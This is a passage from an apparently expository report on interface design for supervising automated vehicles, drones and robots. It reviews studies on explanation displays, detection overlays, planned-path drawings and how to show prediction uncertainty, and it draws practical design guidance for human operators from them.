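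All participants saw which vehicle the software rated better on each measure and its final figures. Half also saw how it calculated those figures, including the weather and other conditions it used. Accepting a correct recommendation counted as a success only if participants also judged correctly whether the information behind it was accurate. Those who saw the calculation did both 94% of the time, compared with 88% for those who didn't. The calculation helped most when the software was less reliable, because people who saw it did not reject good advice from a system they had learned to doubt.

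Showing the calculation made no significant difference overall to how often people rejected wrong plans. Among people who saw it, those with the less reliable software rejected 76% of wrong plans, while those with the more reliable software rejected 65%. Without the calculation, people with the more reliable software rejected 67%. So when the software was usually right, people failed to reject about a third of its wrong plans with either display, even though one display showed exactly where the mistake was.

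Participants with the calculation also made correct decisions faster, averaging 13.5 seconds rather than 18.0, and reported less workload. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people using reliable software did not examine the extra information as closely. The researchers did not track eye movements, though, so some participants may have looked at the calculation and failed to understand it.

Tatasciore and colleagues found the same division in 2025, in two experiments with 73 and 88 students. The software recommended the wrong vehicle on 20% of missions. The detailed display increased acceptance of right recommendations in both experiments; in the first, people accepted 88% with the simple display and 92% with the detailed one. It did not significantly change how often people rejected wrong recommendations in either experiment.

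A gain of four percentage points is worth having, but the kind of mistake that remains also matters. On 100 missions with 80 right recommendations, the gain amounts to about three more good decisions, but the 20 wrong recommendations are as dangerous as before. If rejecting good advice wastes a few minutes and accepting bad advice sends a vehicle into a person, a display could improve the average score without improving safety.

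The team then combined six of its experiments, including these two. Overall, more detail made people more likely to accept right advice and better at telling right advice from wrong. It also shortened decisions, reduced workload and raised trust. But it did not make people better at rejecting wrong advice, and it made them more inclined to agree with the software. These results are consistent enough to take seriously, although they come from one research group and almost the same task each time.

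Several differences may explain why a short explanation prevented mistakes in the Army's first experiment but a full calculation did not in the Australian one. The Army's software was wrong more often, which gave people more cause to check it. It also gave its reason in a single phrase that participants could compare with one message, whereas people using the Australian screen had to compare up to three conditions on the map with their effects on the chart. The simple Australian display also already included the data needed to work out the answer, much like the fuller map in the Army's second experiment, where adding reasons helped little.

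### Letting operators choose

Extra detail might work better if people saw it only when they asked for it. Someone who opens an explanation presumably wants the information and may read it more carefully. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this idea in the 2025 experiments. Each participant used the simple display, the detailed display, and a version that let them choose between the two.

In the first experiment, participants looked at each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty, and then chose a display before seeing the recommendation. They asked for the detailed version on 39% of missions, and 12 of the 73 participants never asked for it. They rated the missions where they chose it as harder, at an average of 5.54 out of 10, compared with 3.86 for the others. The stakes made no significant difference. Participants requested detail on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones,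 even though they had been told that mistakes on high-risk missions would cost them more of their bonus.

In the second experiment, participants started with the simple display and the recommendation, and could press a button to see more at any time. They pressed it on 43% of missions. Of the 88 participants, 21 never pressed it and 12 pressed it every time.

Letting people choose between the displays did not make them more accurate than showing them either one all the time. The test was limited because the detailed display had only a weak advantage in these experiments, which left little room for choice to improve accuracy. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people requested information on 68% of trials. They decided faster than people who had to step through all the information, and were about as accurate.

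Operators can recognise a complicated mission more reliably than they can recognise wrong advice. In the drone example, the missing storm symbol appears only on the detailed chart. The mistake is most likely to get through when the choice looks easy, because the operator won't open the chart. A request button therefore suits information that helps with cases operators can tell are difficult, but it is a poor place for the only clue to a hidden error.

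### How far the 2022 review supports more transparency

Van de Merwe and colleagues were more optimistic. In six of their 17 experiments, people responded to proposals; in five, they supervised a machine and intervened; and in six, they only monitored. Three of the proposal experiments found that transparency made people better at both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. No experiment that measured the accuracy of such decisions found that transparency reduced it. Only two of the 17 found an increase in workload.

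The review's results differ from the Australian results partly because the methods differ. The review compared the direction of each study's findings, because some papers reported too few statistics to combine. Its search ended in January 2021, before either of the Australian papers described here appeared, and it excluded technical reports such as the Army's convoy study, which contains a clear example of extra information making decisions worse. The Australian analysis measures the size of the effects, but only for one task performed by novices.

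Both fit the view that transparency usually helps people use good advice and adds little to their workload. The evidence that it helps them catch bad advice is much weaker. A company should not count an on-screen explanation as a safeguard against its software's mistakes unless its own operators have used it to catch such mistakes.

There are other reasons for caution. Twelve of the 17 experiments used people who were not experts in the job, and some were very small, with as few as 10 participants. Chen, who led the development of the SAT model, also co-authored both the Mercado and colleagues experiment and the Army convoy study. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the convoy study reports several that contradicted its predictions. But more tests by independent groups, with working operators, would help.

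### Why extra information helps some tasks and not others

The benefit of showing more of the system's reasoning depends first on whether the information bears on a decision. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, asked 45 students to monitor a small military robot on a map and answer questions about what it was doing. One group saw the robot's current status, a second also saw areas that would help or hinder it, and a third saw all of this plus its forecasts and uncertainty. The groups did not differ significantly in situation awareness. Bhaskara describes a later experiment with a similar robot, in which showing reasons and predicted outcomes improved awareness, but not when the display also included uncertainty.

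The review, too, found mixed results for monitoring. When people monitor a system without having to make a decision, they have no particular reason to look for one fact over another. The short reason in the convoy experiment was useful because it identified the hazard that mattered for the next choice.

Information also has to be where the operator is already looking. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear control room operators. When the displays showed the automation's activity next to the pumps and valves it controlled, operators responded faster and found the work less demanding. In another experiment, the automation ran the whole plant, and two additional screens showed what it was doing. Operators reported no less workload, and they became worse at noticing when the plant departed from normal. The automation differed as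 well as the layout, so the separate screens may not fully explain the result. Still, it fits the road works experiment, in which people paid little attention to a side panel.

Text usually takes longer to take in than a picture. In the convoy study's second experiment, where the reasons were long, people took about 12.5 seconds to decide with them and 10.9 without. The Australian participants became faster with more detail, probably because the bars and symbols spared them some arithmetic. A remote assistant also needs time to grasp the scene, and traffic keeps moving meanwhile. The convoy simulation, by contrast, paused from when a participant acknowledged a suggestion until they accepted or rejected it. Tatasciore and colleagues note that transparency has not protected people's decisions from the effects of severe time pressure or extra tasks.

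Finally, the operator needs something to check the information against. "The drone will arrive in 24 minutes, with no delay for weather" can be compared with a storm on the map, whereas "The drone is better on time" only restates part of the conclusion.

This comparison is unusually easy in the laboratory, because the map and the commander's messages are always true. On a real vehicle, the labelled boxes, the planned path and the written reason may all depend on the same perception software. If that software mistakes a plastic sheet for a solid object, all three will repeat the error. An operator can catch it only with evidence from another source, usually the camera picture.

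Some operators will not check a system's suggestions even when the display makes checking easy. In the second convoy experiment, Wright and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure people's tendency to be complacent about automation. When suggestions came without reasons, people with high and low scores rejected similar numbers of wrong ones. When reasons were included, the less complacent people rejected more, although the difference between these patterns was not statistically significant. Practice also affects how much a display helps. In the second of the 2025 experiments, the detailed display had no measurable advantage during the first block of 50 missions and improved accuracy and speed only in the last block. A company that tests a new display for an hour may therefore reject one that experienced operators would find useful.

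### Deciding what to show

Designers can't decide what belongs on the screen just by choosing a SAT level, because one reason may be essential while another at the same level is useless.

1. List the answers the operator can give, such as the four open to the assistant when the delivery robot stopped at the pallet.
2. For each piece of information, identify which answer it could change. If it couldn't change any of them, leave it off the operator's screen. Engineers can still keep it in the log.
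3. List the ways in which the software could be wrong. For each, find something independent that would reveal the error, and put it next to the software's version. If the operator has no way to check a claim, a more detailed explanation of it may only make it more persuasive.
4. Measure how long operators take to use the information while they are doing the rest of the job. If they take too long, try replacing text with a drawing, or cut the number of items.
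5. Put information behind a button only if operators can tell from the main screen when they need it. Anything that reveals an otherwise invisible mistake should stay in view.
6. Remove numbers that operators don't know how to act on, or give them a rule for using them.

For the delivery robot, the result might look like this:

| Information | When to show it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is waiting, and its planned path | Always | The assistant needs to know what the robot will do if nobody answers |
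| Measured and required width, drawn across the gap in the camera picture | Always | This test stopped the robot, and the picture can reveal that the obstacle is only plastic |
| The man's predicted movement | Always | It affects whether to wait, and the assistant has little time to request it |
| Length of the detour over the crossing | On request | It matters only if the gap is really blocked, which the assistant can judge first |
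| The planner's internal cost for every rejected path | Never | The assistant can't interpret the figures or use them to choose an answer |

The display should show the width on the camera picture, because a separate line of text would make the assistant look back and forth to find out what the software had measured. A line drawn across the gap and labelled 0.55 metres would let the assistant see that the measurement ends at the plastic sheet.

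The company should then test the screen with both right and wrong advice, and count how often assistants reject good advice and how often they accept bad advice. If an additional item makes them accept more of both, whether to show it depends on how serious each mistake is. Turning a robot round unnecessarily may delay a delivery by five minutes. Sending it into a gap that is too narrow could trap it against a wall or injure someone, so for this decision it would be reasonable to accept a few more detours to reduce wrong approvals.

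## Drawing what the system sees, predicts and plans

Once designers know which facts an operator needs, they have to show them as marks on a picture. An overlay may include boxes, arrows, a planned path and a marker on whatever made the machine brake or stop. A robot that shares control with a person may highlight the object it is about to reach for. A red box may mean "pedestrian", "danger" or "the object you want me to pick up", depending on who designed the screen.

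Much of the research uses augmented reality, which overlays graphics on a person's view of their real surroundings, for example on a windscreen. Designers can put the same graphics on a remote operator's video, but most of the vehicle experiments tested passengers or drivers, and many measured only trust or comfort.

### Boxes and colours on detected objects

A box round an object normally means the software has detected something there, and its colour or label gives the type. Some displays instead colour the whole object, using semantic segmentation, in which software assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as vehicle or pedestrian. Colouring shows more exactly than a box where the software has placed the object's edges. On the delivery robot's screen, it would show that the software had counted the plastic sheet as part of the pallet, whereas a bulging box might just look badly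 drawn.

*Augmented Reality User Interfaces for First Responders* (2025), a review, describes interviews in which emergency workers wanted highlighting to show the size and shape of important objects. The review found object highlighting in 20 papers, but some of them implied that it worked without testing it.

A box drawn around an object doesn't show how far away the object is or whether the planner is taking it into account, so a box around a pedestrian doesn't mean the vehicle will stop.

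An object without a box is harder to interpret. *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?* (Colley, Krauß and colleagues, 2021) describes a display for a simulated car that gave each object a priority score and coloured only those scoring above 5. A nearby vehicle scored 6, but when it was more than 20 metres away its score fell to 4 and the colour disappeared, although the car still detected it. This reduced clutter, which is reasonable for a passenger, but a safety operator couldn't tell whether the software had missed an uncoloured vehicle 30 metres ahead or judged it unimportant.

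Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, expected people to assume that the vehicle had not detected an unmarked object, so they proposed highlighting everything relevant to the driving task. A screen for operators could give low-priority objects a thin grey outline. Any unmarked object would then be one the software had missed, but the display would be more cluttered.

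Boxes can also mark hazards. Srinivasan, Tribulowski and Lindner (2024), in *Evaluation of Different HMIs to Improve Operator Hazard Perception and User Experience*, tested this on 37 people at a remote driving desk with three large monitors, a steering wheel and pedals. Each person watched 15 half-minute videos of real streets, nine of which contained a hazard. The hazard videos had no overlay, boxes on possible hazards, or boxes with a warning sign. Participants found the task easier with boxes, rating its difficulty at 2.18 out of 7 versus 2.74 without. The warning sign made no further difference.

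Boxes also made participants slightly more likely to identify the hazard. Among the individual hazard types, the improvement was significant only for indirect clues, such as an empty pushchair or a child's toy car between parked vehicles. Yet six participants found the boxes on these objects misleading. A box round an empty pushchair shows the operator where to look, but the operator still has to realise that a child may be hidden nearby. A short label might make that clearer.

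Participants watched recordings, so pressing the brake pedal did not control a vehicle. Srinivasan and colleagues also did not test how people respond when the software misses a hazard and draws no box, which is when a remote driver would most need to look beyond the overlay.

### Predicted paths of other road users

Predicted paths help an operator decide whether to wait, but a single arrow doesn't show the alternatives. The software may calculate that a pedestrian is only slightly more likely to cross than to stop at the kerb, yet draw the same arrow as for someone already halfway across. A display can add signs of likely error. The arrow's length could also represent the next second, the next five seconds or the person's speed, so designers should choose one meaning and teach it to operators.

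Colley and colleagues (2022) tested drawings of what a vehicle's software detects, predicts and plans. Their 216 participants, recruited online in the United States, each watched a video of the same ride through the centre of Ulm, Germany. The video's eight versions covered every combination of the three drawings, including none. For predictions, circles above pedestrians showed whether the software expected them to cross, and arrows showed where vehicles were heading.

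| Average rating | Without predictions | With predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload (1–20) | 9.89 | 12.40 |
| Too many graphics (1–7) | 2.53 | 4.16 |
| Vehicle recognises all pedestrians (1–7) | 5.65 | 4.51 |

The driving was identical in every version, so the drawings must have lowered people's opinion of the vehicle. A real neural network produced the pedestrian predictions, and some were wrong. The researchers suggest that participants compared these predictions with their own. Participants rated the vehicle better when no predictions were shown, which the researchers interpret as a sign of overtrust. In their view, people who couldn't see the software's mistakes assumed it made few.

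If so, the drawings helped the operator by exposing a weakness. But people can think less of the vehicle overall without noticing a particular error in time to act on it. The extra workload would also be a problem for someone watching several robots. It seems sensible to draw predictions only for people and vehicles that could cross the machine's path.

Opposite predictions also need clearly different colours. In this display, a light blue circle marked a pedestrian predicted to stay on the pavement, and a dark blue circle marked one predicted to cross. The two shades may be hard to tell apart, especially on compressed video.

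### The machine's planned path

The planned path shows where the machine will go if nobody intervenes, which helps operators decide whether to take over. A line or band on the ground means only that the planner is treating the space as clear, but operators can easily mistake it for a lane that is actually clear. If the perception software has missed a bollard, the line can run straight through it.

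The line's length can mislead too. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) presents a prototype screen for remote assistants in which the projected path gets longer as the vehicle goes faster. A line covering the next three seconds would be 30 metres long at 10 metres per second and 6 metres at 2 metres per second. An operator who doesn't know that the length depends on speed may think a long line means the software is confident about the road ahead.

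A planned path that runs into an obstacle can reveal a silent failure, in which the automation misses a hazard and gives no warning. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 drivers in a moving simulator. The display showed boxes on detected objects, a green line for the next three to five seconds of the planned path, both, or neither. Half the drivers drove by day and half at night. Each met six hazards that the car failed to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. Depending on the display, the overlay left out the hazard's box, drew the path into the hazard, or did both.

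Drivers took over successfully in about 85% of the events. The type of display had no significant direct effect on success, but daylight and an unobstructed view of the hazard made a large difference. Drivers with boxes alone rated their situation awareness 0.61 points higher on a seven-point scale than drivers with no overlay, and 0.45 points higher than those with boxes and a path. Drivers who felt more aware were more likely to take over successfully, and the researchers argue that the displays helped indirectly by improving awareness. But drivers gave these ratings after each event, so a successful takeover may have made them feel more aware.

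The trust ratings are more worrying. Trust averaged about 46 points across all the drivers. It was 15.5 points higher with the planned path than with no overlay, and 20.8 points higher with both the path and the boxes, even though the car had failed in every event the drivers rated. They may have trusted it more because they could see where it was going, which would be reasonable. Still, operators are poor safeguards if they trust the car more each time the display reveals a failure.

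Other experiments give better reasons for showing the path. Wang and colleagues cite *Projecting the planned trajectory of a Level-2 automated vehicle in the windshield* (Jung, Labriola and Baek, 2023) as evidence that showing the path improves drivers' responses to silent failures. The US Department of Transportation (2024) summarises another simulator study, in which displays with pointers for the planned trajectory reduced collisions by 56% to 90%. With one version of the display, drivers took hold of the wheel an average of 4.02 seconds before the collision would have happened, compared with 2.20 seconds for another version.

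The 48-driver experiment found no direct effect, but this is weak evidence against these results because the experiment had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display, by the researchers' calculation. Of all the patterns, showing the planned path has the best evidence of helping people step in when a vehicle is wrong, though that evidence comes from drivers in simulators.

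The planned path probably works best when the display also shows what the software has detected. In the 216-person comparison, participants found the reasons for the vehicle's behaviour less clear when they saw the path alone than when they saw it with coloured objects. The path also lowered trust, from 3.54 to 3.11 out of 5. (A later paper by some of the same researchers wrongly describes this as an increase.) The path raised trust in another experiment, but neither change shows whether drawing it helps an operator.

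### Markers for the cause of a manoeuvre

When a vehicle stops in a busy street, a remote assistant may see twenty objects and need to know which one matters. The display in *Guiding, not Driving* puts a red circle round the obstacle that caused the request for help, such as police vehicles blocking the road. The circle is in the middle of the screen, where the assistant is already looking, and can save them from searching the whole picture.

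Marking an object on the display can also oversimplify the cause. A circle round the delivery robot's pallet, for example, would need the measured width beside it to show which test had failed. If several objects contributed, marking only the nearest could lead the assistant to deal with that one and then wonder why the robot still won't move.

Symbols that look like physical objects can also be mistaken for real ones. The same prototype draws a virtual red wall in front of the vehicle to show that it is braking. The wall is hard to miss, but an operator who has just connected might read it as a barrier or a closed road. The prototype also shows brake lights on the picture of the vehicle, which are less likely to be misread this way.

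*Catch My Drift* (Lindemann, Lee and Rigoll, 2018) provides the strongest evidence that such markers help people understand a scene. It describes an augmented-reality windscreen designed to explain a self-driving car's sudden manoeuvres. The display outlined possible threats in yellow and direct threats in red, and drew a bar across the road at the car's predicted stopping point after hard braking. Red arrows showed traffic approaching a junction, and cubes floated above vehicles that were behaving dangerously. Panels at the edge gave information such as who had right of way.

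Thirty-two people each took four simulated rides of about three minutes, with and without the display, in clear weather and in fog that limited visibility to about 50 metres. The researchers paused each ride several times, blacked out the scene and asked questions such as why the car had just slowed down. The table shows participants' average score as a share of the available points.

| | Basic display | Full display |
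|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Fog | 0.39 | 0.65 |

Both improvements were statistically significant, and the scores measure what people knew, unlike self-ratings. On average, people with the full display in fog scored higher than people with the basic display in clear weather.

However, the experiment tested only a display that was always right. One question asked which directions other cars were coming from, and the red arrows gave the answer directly. If an arrow had been missing, a participant who relied on the display would have confidently given a wrong answer. Lindemann and colleagues also gave points for identifying real threats but did not deduct any for false ones, because participants disagreed about what counted as a threat. The score therefore would not identify an operator who sees false threats and stops the vehicle needlessly. Participants also saw all the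 markers together, so the experiment cannot show which ones helped.

The full display also seems to have made it harder for people to judge their own awareness. In fog with the basic display, participants who rated their awareness highly tended to score well on the questions (a correlation of 0.58), but with the full display the correlation was not significant. A remote assistant who feels well informed because the screen is full of markers may not think to ask for another camera view.

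Showing the cause at all may matter more than how the designer draws it. The virtual-reality experiment by Colley and colleagues compared the priority colouring with a warning symbol on a small windscreen display, a circle that moved with the object, a strip of light pointing towards the object, and no display. Twenty people tried all five, and on each ride a child, a dog and a person with a visual impairment crossed in front of the car. Participants trusted the car more and felt safer with any of the displays than with none, but hardly any ratings differed significantly between the four designs. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed modest differences. Some of the displays also included the same text, such as "Vehicle brakes, child on street", which may explain most of the improvement.

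Text alone can have a similar effect. In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022) showed 340 people driving videos, most with written explanations, in an online study. Trust was highest when the text identified the relevant object and explained what it meant for the vehicle, without adding a prediction. Mental workload was also higher with this version, possibly because people worked harder to interpret it.

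### A robot's inferred goal

Some robots combine an operator's commands with their own. A person pushes a joystick towards a cup, for instance, and the robot guesses that the cup is the goal and helps to guide its arm there. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) describe the usual way of combining the two:

**Arm movement = (1 − α) × person's command + α × robot's command**

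The value of α lies between 0 and 1, and rises as the robot becomes more confident in its guess. Suppose the person steers left towards a cup at 10 centimetres per second, but the robot is fairly sure the goal is a bottle on the right and steers towards it at the same speed. If α is 0.7, the person contributes 3 centimetres per second to the left and the robot 7 to the right, so the arm moves right at 4 centimetres per second. Without a display, the person may think the joystick is faulty, whereas a box drawn round the bottle shows at once that the robot has guessed wrong.

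The study tested 25 people with a real robot arm. In one task they put bottles and condiments on shelves, and in a harder one they sorted recycling from a cluttered table. The robot either gave no feedback or presented its guess in one of four ways. One screen put a single box on the most likely object. Another put boxes on all the candidates, with labels and confidence figures. The other two ways used speech. One named the likely object, and the other also gave the confidence figures. The same software controlled the arm throughout.

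All four kinds of feedback increased the share of time the robot spent pursuing the right goal. They also reduced how often it switched between goals, which suggests that people corrected it sooner. The four kinds did not differ significantly from each other, so seeing the goal seems to have been enough, and the extra confidence figures brought no measurable gain in coordination.

Preferences depended on the task. For the shelves, 52% preferred the detailed screen and 24% the single box. For the cluttered table, 48% preferred the single box and 16% the detailed screen. One participant reported ignoring the labels and numbers during sorting. Trust rose significantly only with the single box during sorting, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7.

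The box in this study came from the same estimate that guided the arm, so it reflected the robot's actual goal. But it shows only which object the robot is aiming for, and operators could easily take it to mean that the arm has a safe route or a firm grip. The box also looks the same as one that means "detected", so a screen that shows both should use different shapes.

### Evidence from passengers and from operators

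A passenger can benefit from a display that only reassures them, and if the car is reliable, greater trust may be the right response. But an operator has to notice when the machine is wrong, so a display that raises trust without helping them spot errors could make them worse at the job.

*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, July 2026) shows how far the two aims can diverge. In this three-day online study, 74 people took simulated rides in a self-driving car. Software could adjust 16 settings of the overlay, such as the size of the planned path or the transparency of the colours on detected objects. For some participants, the software kept changing the design on the second and third days based on their ratings. Others kept the design they had at the end of the first day, and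 a few had no overlay.

Among people whose displays kept changing, mental workload fell from 7.3 to 4.4 out of 20 over the three days, and trust rose from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5. On average, they rated their displays' usefulness at 6.29 out of 7, compared with 4.93 among people with fixed designs. The gap in trust between the groups did not grow significantly over the three days, so it is less certain that the continued changes caused the gap.

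These results are not a good reason for a company to design operators' screens from their ratings. The software could switch off the planned path or the colours on detected objects. Someone who found the colours irritating might rate the display higher without them, but would then be unable to see that the car had missed a pedestrian. Colley and colleagues point out that they did not measure situation awareness or takeover performance, and that the changes could affect how people monitor the car. Operators who share a desk would also have a problem if the same colour or line looked different on every shift.

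The passenger studies are still useful for some purposes. A picture that looks cluttered from the passenger seat will probably look cluttered to an operator at a desk, who has more to do. The windscreen experiment shows that accurate markers can help people understand a scene they can barely see, and a remote operator with poor video is in a similar position. Its designers were less concerned about attentional tunnelling, where people concentrate on the graphics and overlook the rest of the scene, because their passengers had nothing to do. Operators have work to do and need to avoid it. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025) reports an experiment on real roads in which drivers detected objects at significantly shorter distances with graphics of medium or high visual demand than in the baseline condition.

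The silent-failure experiments are closer to an operator's job because the drivers had to catch errors. Their results apply most directly to safety operators on board, who can compare the overlay with the road through the windscreen. A remote operator has to compare it with delayed video, and may miss an obstacle that the camera shows poorly. The remote driving experiment used a suitable desk and real video, but it tested how people recognised hazards, not how they controlled a vehicle. The robot study is the best guide to shared control because it measured what people did while operating a real machine. However, its participants could see the arm directly and corrected it continuously, whereas a remote assistant may give one answer and move on to another vehicle.

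Trust and comfort ratings are not evidence of safety, even from a large sample. Evidence of safety requires tests in which operators see missing boxes, wrong predictions and paths that run into obstacles. The table below lists signs that could reveal such errors, along with the misreadings that training should address.

| Pattern | Use | Failure sign | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box or colour on an object | Check what the software has detected | A visible object has no mark, or the mark covers empty space | "No box means it isn't important" |
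| Predicted path | Decide whether to wait for someone | The arrow disagrees with how the person is moving, or keeps changing | "They will certainly go that way" |
| Planned path | Decide whether to step in | The line runs through an object or into a blocked area | "The line shows that the way is clear" |
| Cause marker | Choose an answer to a request for help | The marked object has gone, but the machine still doesn't move | "This is the only thing stopping it" |
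| Inferred goal | Correct a robot before it reaches the wrong object | The highlight is on the wrong object or keeps switching | "It can reach and grasp this safely" |

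## Showing uncertainty and confidence

An arrow alone doesn't show the software's confidence in a prediction, so designers can add a percentage, a colour or a shaded area. Operators can then check low-confidence predictions more carefully, if the displayed confidence is accurate and they read it correctly.

### What a confidence figure must satisfy

A confidence figure is well calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. For example, about 90% of the cases marked 90% should be correct.

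A model's raw scores may not meet this test. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Predictions* that the calculation depends on the type of model. A neural network's score usually comes from its last layer, which turns the network's output into shares that add up to 100%. A random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, can use the proportion of trees that voted for an answer. Both scores come from the model's internal calculations, so a designer has to compare them with actual outcomes.

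Suppose a delivery robot's software predicts 500 times, with 90% confidence, that a pedestrian will stop and let the robot pass. If only 390 of the pedestrians stop, the display should show 78% instead of 90%. The designer repeats the comparison for predictions marked 60%, 70% and 80%, adjusts the display to match the results, and tests the adjustment on new data. This requires large samples, because even perfectly calibrated 90% predictions would be right in 16 or fewer of 20 cases about 13% of the time.

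An average can also hide a serious error. If three-quarters of the predictions are from daytime and 96% of those are right, but only 72% of the night-time ones are, the overall figure is 90%. An operator on the night shift who relied on that figure would trust the predictions too much. The designer should therefore check accuracy separately in darkness, rain and other difficult conditions. Also, if assistants hold the robot back whenever its confidence is low, nobody finds out whether it could have gone.

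A confidence score can be well calibrated without being useful. Software that is right 80% of the time could display "80%" beside every prediction and be perfectly calibrated, but the operator would learn nothing about which predictions to check.

Behzad and colleagues tested how people use confidence figures. Their 272 online participants guessed whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year, based on facts such as age and education. Most participants also saw suggestions from an AI model that was right in 32 of 40 cases (80%). People working alone got 78.0% right, people who saw only the suggestions got 79.0%, and people who also saw the model's confidence got 82.5%. The last group did significantly better than people working alone and slightly better than the model.

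The researchers had chosen the eight wrong suggestions so that the model's confidence was low for four and misleadingly high for the other four. People who saw confidence figures followed fewer of the low-confidence wrong suggestions than people who saw only the suggestions, but more of the high-confidence ones. Guessing incomes is very different from supervising a vehicle, but the same could happen with the delivery robot. If its software classified the plastic sheet as solid with 97% confidence, showing that figure could make the assistant more likely to turn the robot round.

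### Numbers, colours, regions and sampled paths

Numbers are the most precise option, and a company can attach a rule to them, such as checking a second camera whenever confidence is below 70%. However, operators must know what the number refers to. "Pedestrian 95%" may mean that the object is almost certainly a pedestrian, without indicating whether that person will cross.

Colour bands are quicker to compare than numbers when someone is watching ten robots, but they lose detail. If amber covers 60% to 85%, 61% and 84% look identical, while 84% and 86% look different. Operators may take green to mean "safe" when it only means "confident". Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, cite two earlier studies in which graphics conveyed uncertainty as effectively as words or numbers for a decision task. A designer can therefore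 choose between colour bands and numbers largely by how much time the operator has and whether the job needs an exact threshold.

A shaded region round a pedestrian's predicted position shows where they might go, which a number or a colour alone cannot. The region's shape also shows which part of the prediction is uncertain. If the software can predict the pedestrian's direction confidently but not their speed, the region will be long and narrow.

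A single region works badly when there are two distinct possibilities. Suppose a pedestrian will either stop at the kerb or be two metres into the road. An ellipse based on the average would be centred one metre into the road, where the person is unlikely to be. Sampled paths avoid this by showing several possible futures, with some lines stopping at the kerb and others continuing across. If seven of ten lines cross the road, the operator can see that crossing is more likely without interpreting a percentage.

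Sampled paths can also leave out an important outcome. If a display draws ten paths, an outcome with a 5% chance will be missing about 60% of the time. Drawing more paths makes such omissions less likely but adds clutter, and ten paths for each of five pedestrians already make 50 lines. Designers could draw sampled paths only for the one or two people whose movements affect the robot's next decision.

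### An accurate ellipse that misleads

Many prediction systems describe a position with a two-dimensional normal distribution, in which outcomes cluster round the most likely point. The standard deviation measures how widely they spread. For a single measurement, such as distance along a line, about 68% of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two. These figures, which many people learn at school or university, don't apply to an ellipse on a map.

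For an ellipse drawn at *k* standard deviations, the formula is:

**Share of outcomes inside = 1 − e^(−k²/2)**

| Standard deviations | Along a line | Inside the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 39% |
| 2 | 95% | 86% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 98.9% |

The share is smaller because the pedestrian has to be close to the predicted position in two directions at once. If errors in the two directions are independent, the chance of being within one standard deviation in both is 68% of 68%, or about 47%. That is the chance of landing in a rectangle, and the ellipse leaves out the rectangle's corners, which brings the share down to 39%.

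Suppose the software predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in each direction, and the display shows a circle with a radius of one metre, or two standard deviations. An operator who remembers the one-dimensional rule that about 95% of outcomes fall within two standard deviations will expect about one pedestrian in 20 to end up outside the circle, but the true figure is more than one in eight. The operator has misread a correct drawing, but if the designer labels the circle "95%", the display itself is wrong. A circle containing 95% of outcomes needs a radius of 2.45 standard deviations, or about 1.22 metres.

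Specialists make this mistake too. Wang, Shi and Miao (2015), in *Confidence Analysis of Standard Deviational Ellipse and Its Extension*, found it in the help pages of the mapping program ArcGIS, which gave roughly 68%, 95% and 99% for ellipses of one, two and three standard deviations. A safer method would be to choose the share of people the ellipse should contain, calculate its size from that share, and label it in plain words, such as "9 in 10 people end up inside". The designer should then check the label against recorded journeys, because real pedestrians' positions may not follow a normal distribution.

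People tend to read the edge of a region as a sharp boundary, even when the region is correctly labelled. The best-known example is the cone on hurricane maps, which shows where the centre of the storm is likely to go. Some people assume that anywhere outside the cone is safe, although damaging winds can reach well beyond it. People also treat the most likely forecast as certain. In August 2004, many Florida residents watched the line down the middle of Hurricane Charley's cone, which pointed towards Tampa. The storm surprised many of them by coming ashore much further south, near Punta Gorda, which was inside the cone.

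The uncertainty region drawn around a pedestrian normally shows where the centre of the person's body may be, so someone standing on its edge already extends beyond it. A robot that just clears the edge could still hit an arm or a pushchair. Operators might be less likely to treat the edge as a safe limit if the region faded gradually instead of ending in a solid outline, but a designer would need to test this by asking them whether they would send a robot along a path just outside the edge.

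In a driving simulator study by Krueger, however, participants easily understood assistance signals that included uncertainty about location, and used them to drive more safely. They also rated these signals just as useful as more precise ones. People can evidently use spatial uncertainty when a signal conveys it well, so the difficulty may lie in how particular displays draw it.

### A ship-collision aid with two kinds of explanation

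In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) tested two ways of helping people judge an imperfect aid: explaining its rules beforehand and showing its confidence in each recommendation.

In the first experiment, 72 psychology students steered a simulated ship away from another one. Each student completed 40 trials on their own computer. Sixteen seconds into a trial, the aid recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. The student then had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose a narrow or wide turn in either direction. After each trial, the student saw a score. The ship needed to turn in 32 of the 40 trials, and the aid recommended the wrong direction in four of those 32. Students knew that the aid could be wrong, but not how often.

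Navigation rules favoured turning right, to pass behind the other ship. The aid gave equal weight to these rules, the distance between the ships, and staying close to the original course. Because the researchers told students about these three factors in advance, a student who saw the aid recommend turning left could infer that the aid had factored in the rules but the other two factors had outweighed them.

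When the advice was correct, students followed 82% of recommendations to turn right and 61% of those to turn left. Pharmer and colleagues compare the 61% with 48% in earlier research and credit the explanation for the increase. But every student in this experiment received the explanation, so the comparison is with a separate experiment that had different participants and possibly differed in other ways. The 2025 paper also gives the earlier figure for left turns as 48% in one place and 63% in another. If 63% is correct, there was no improvement.

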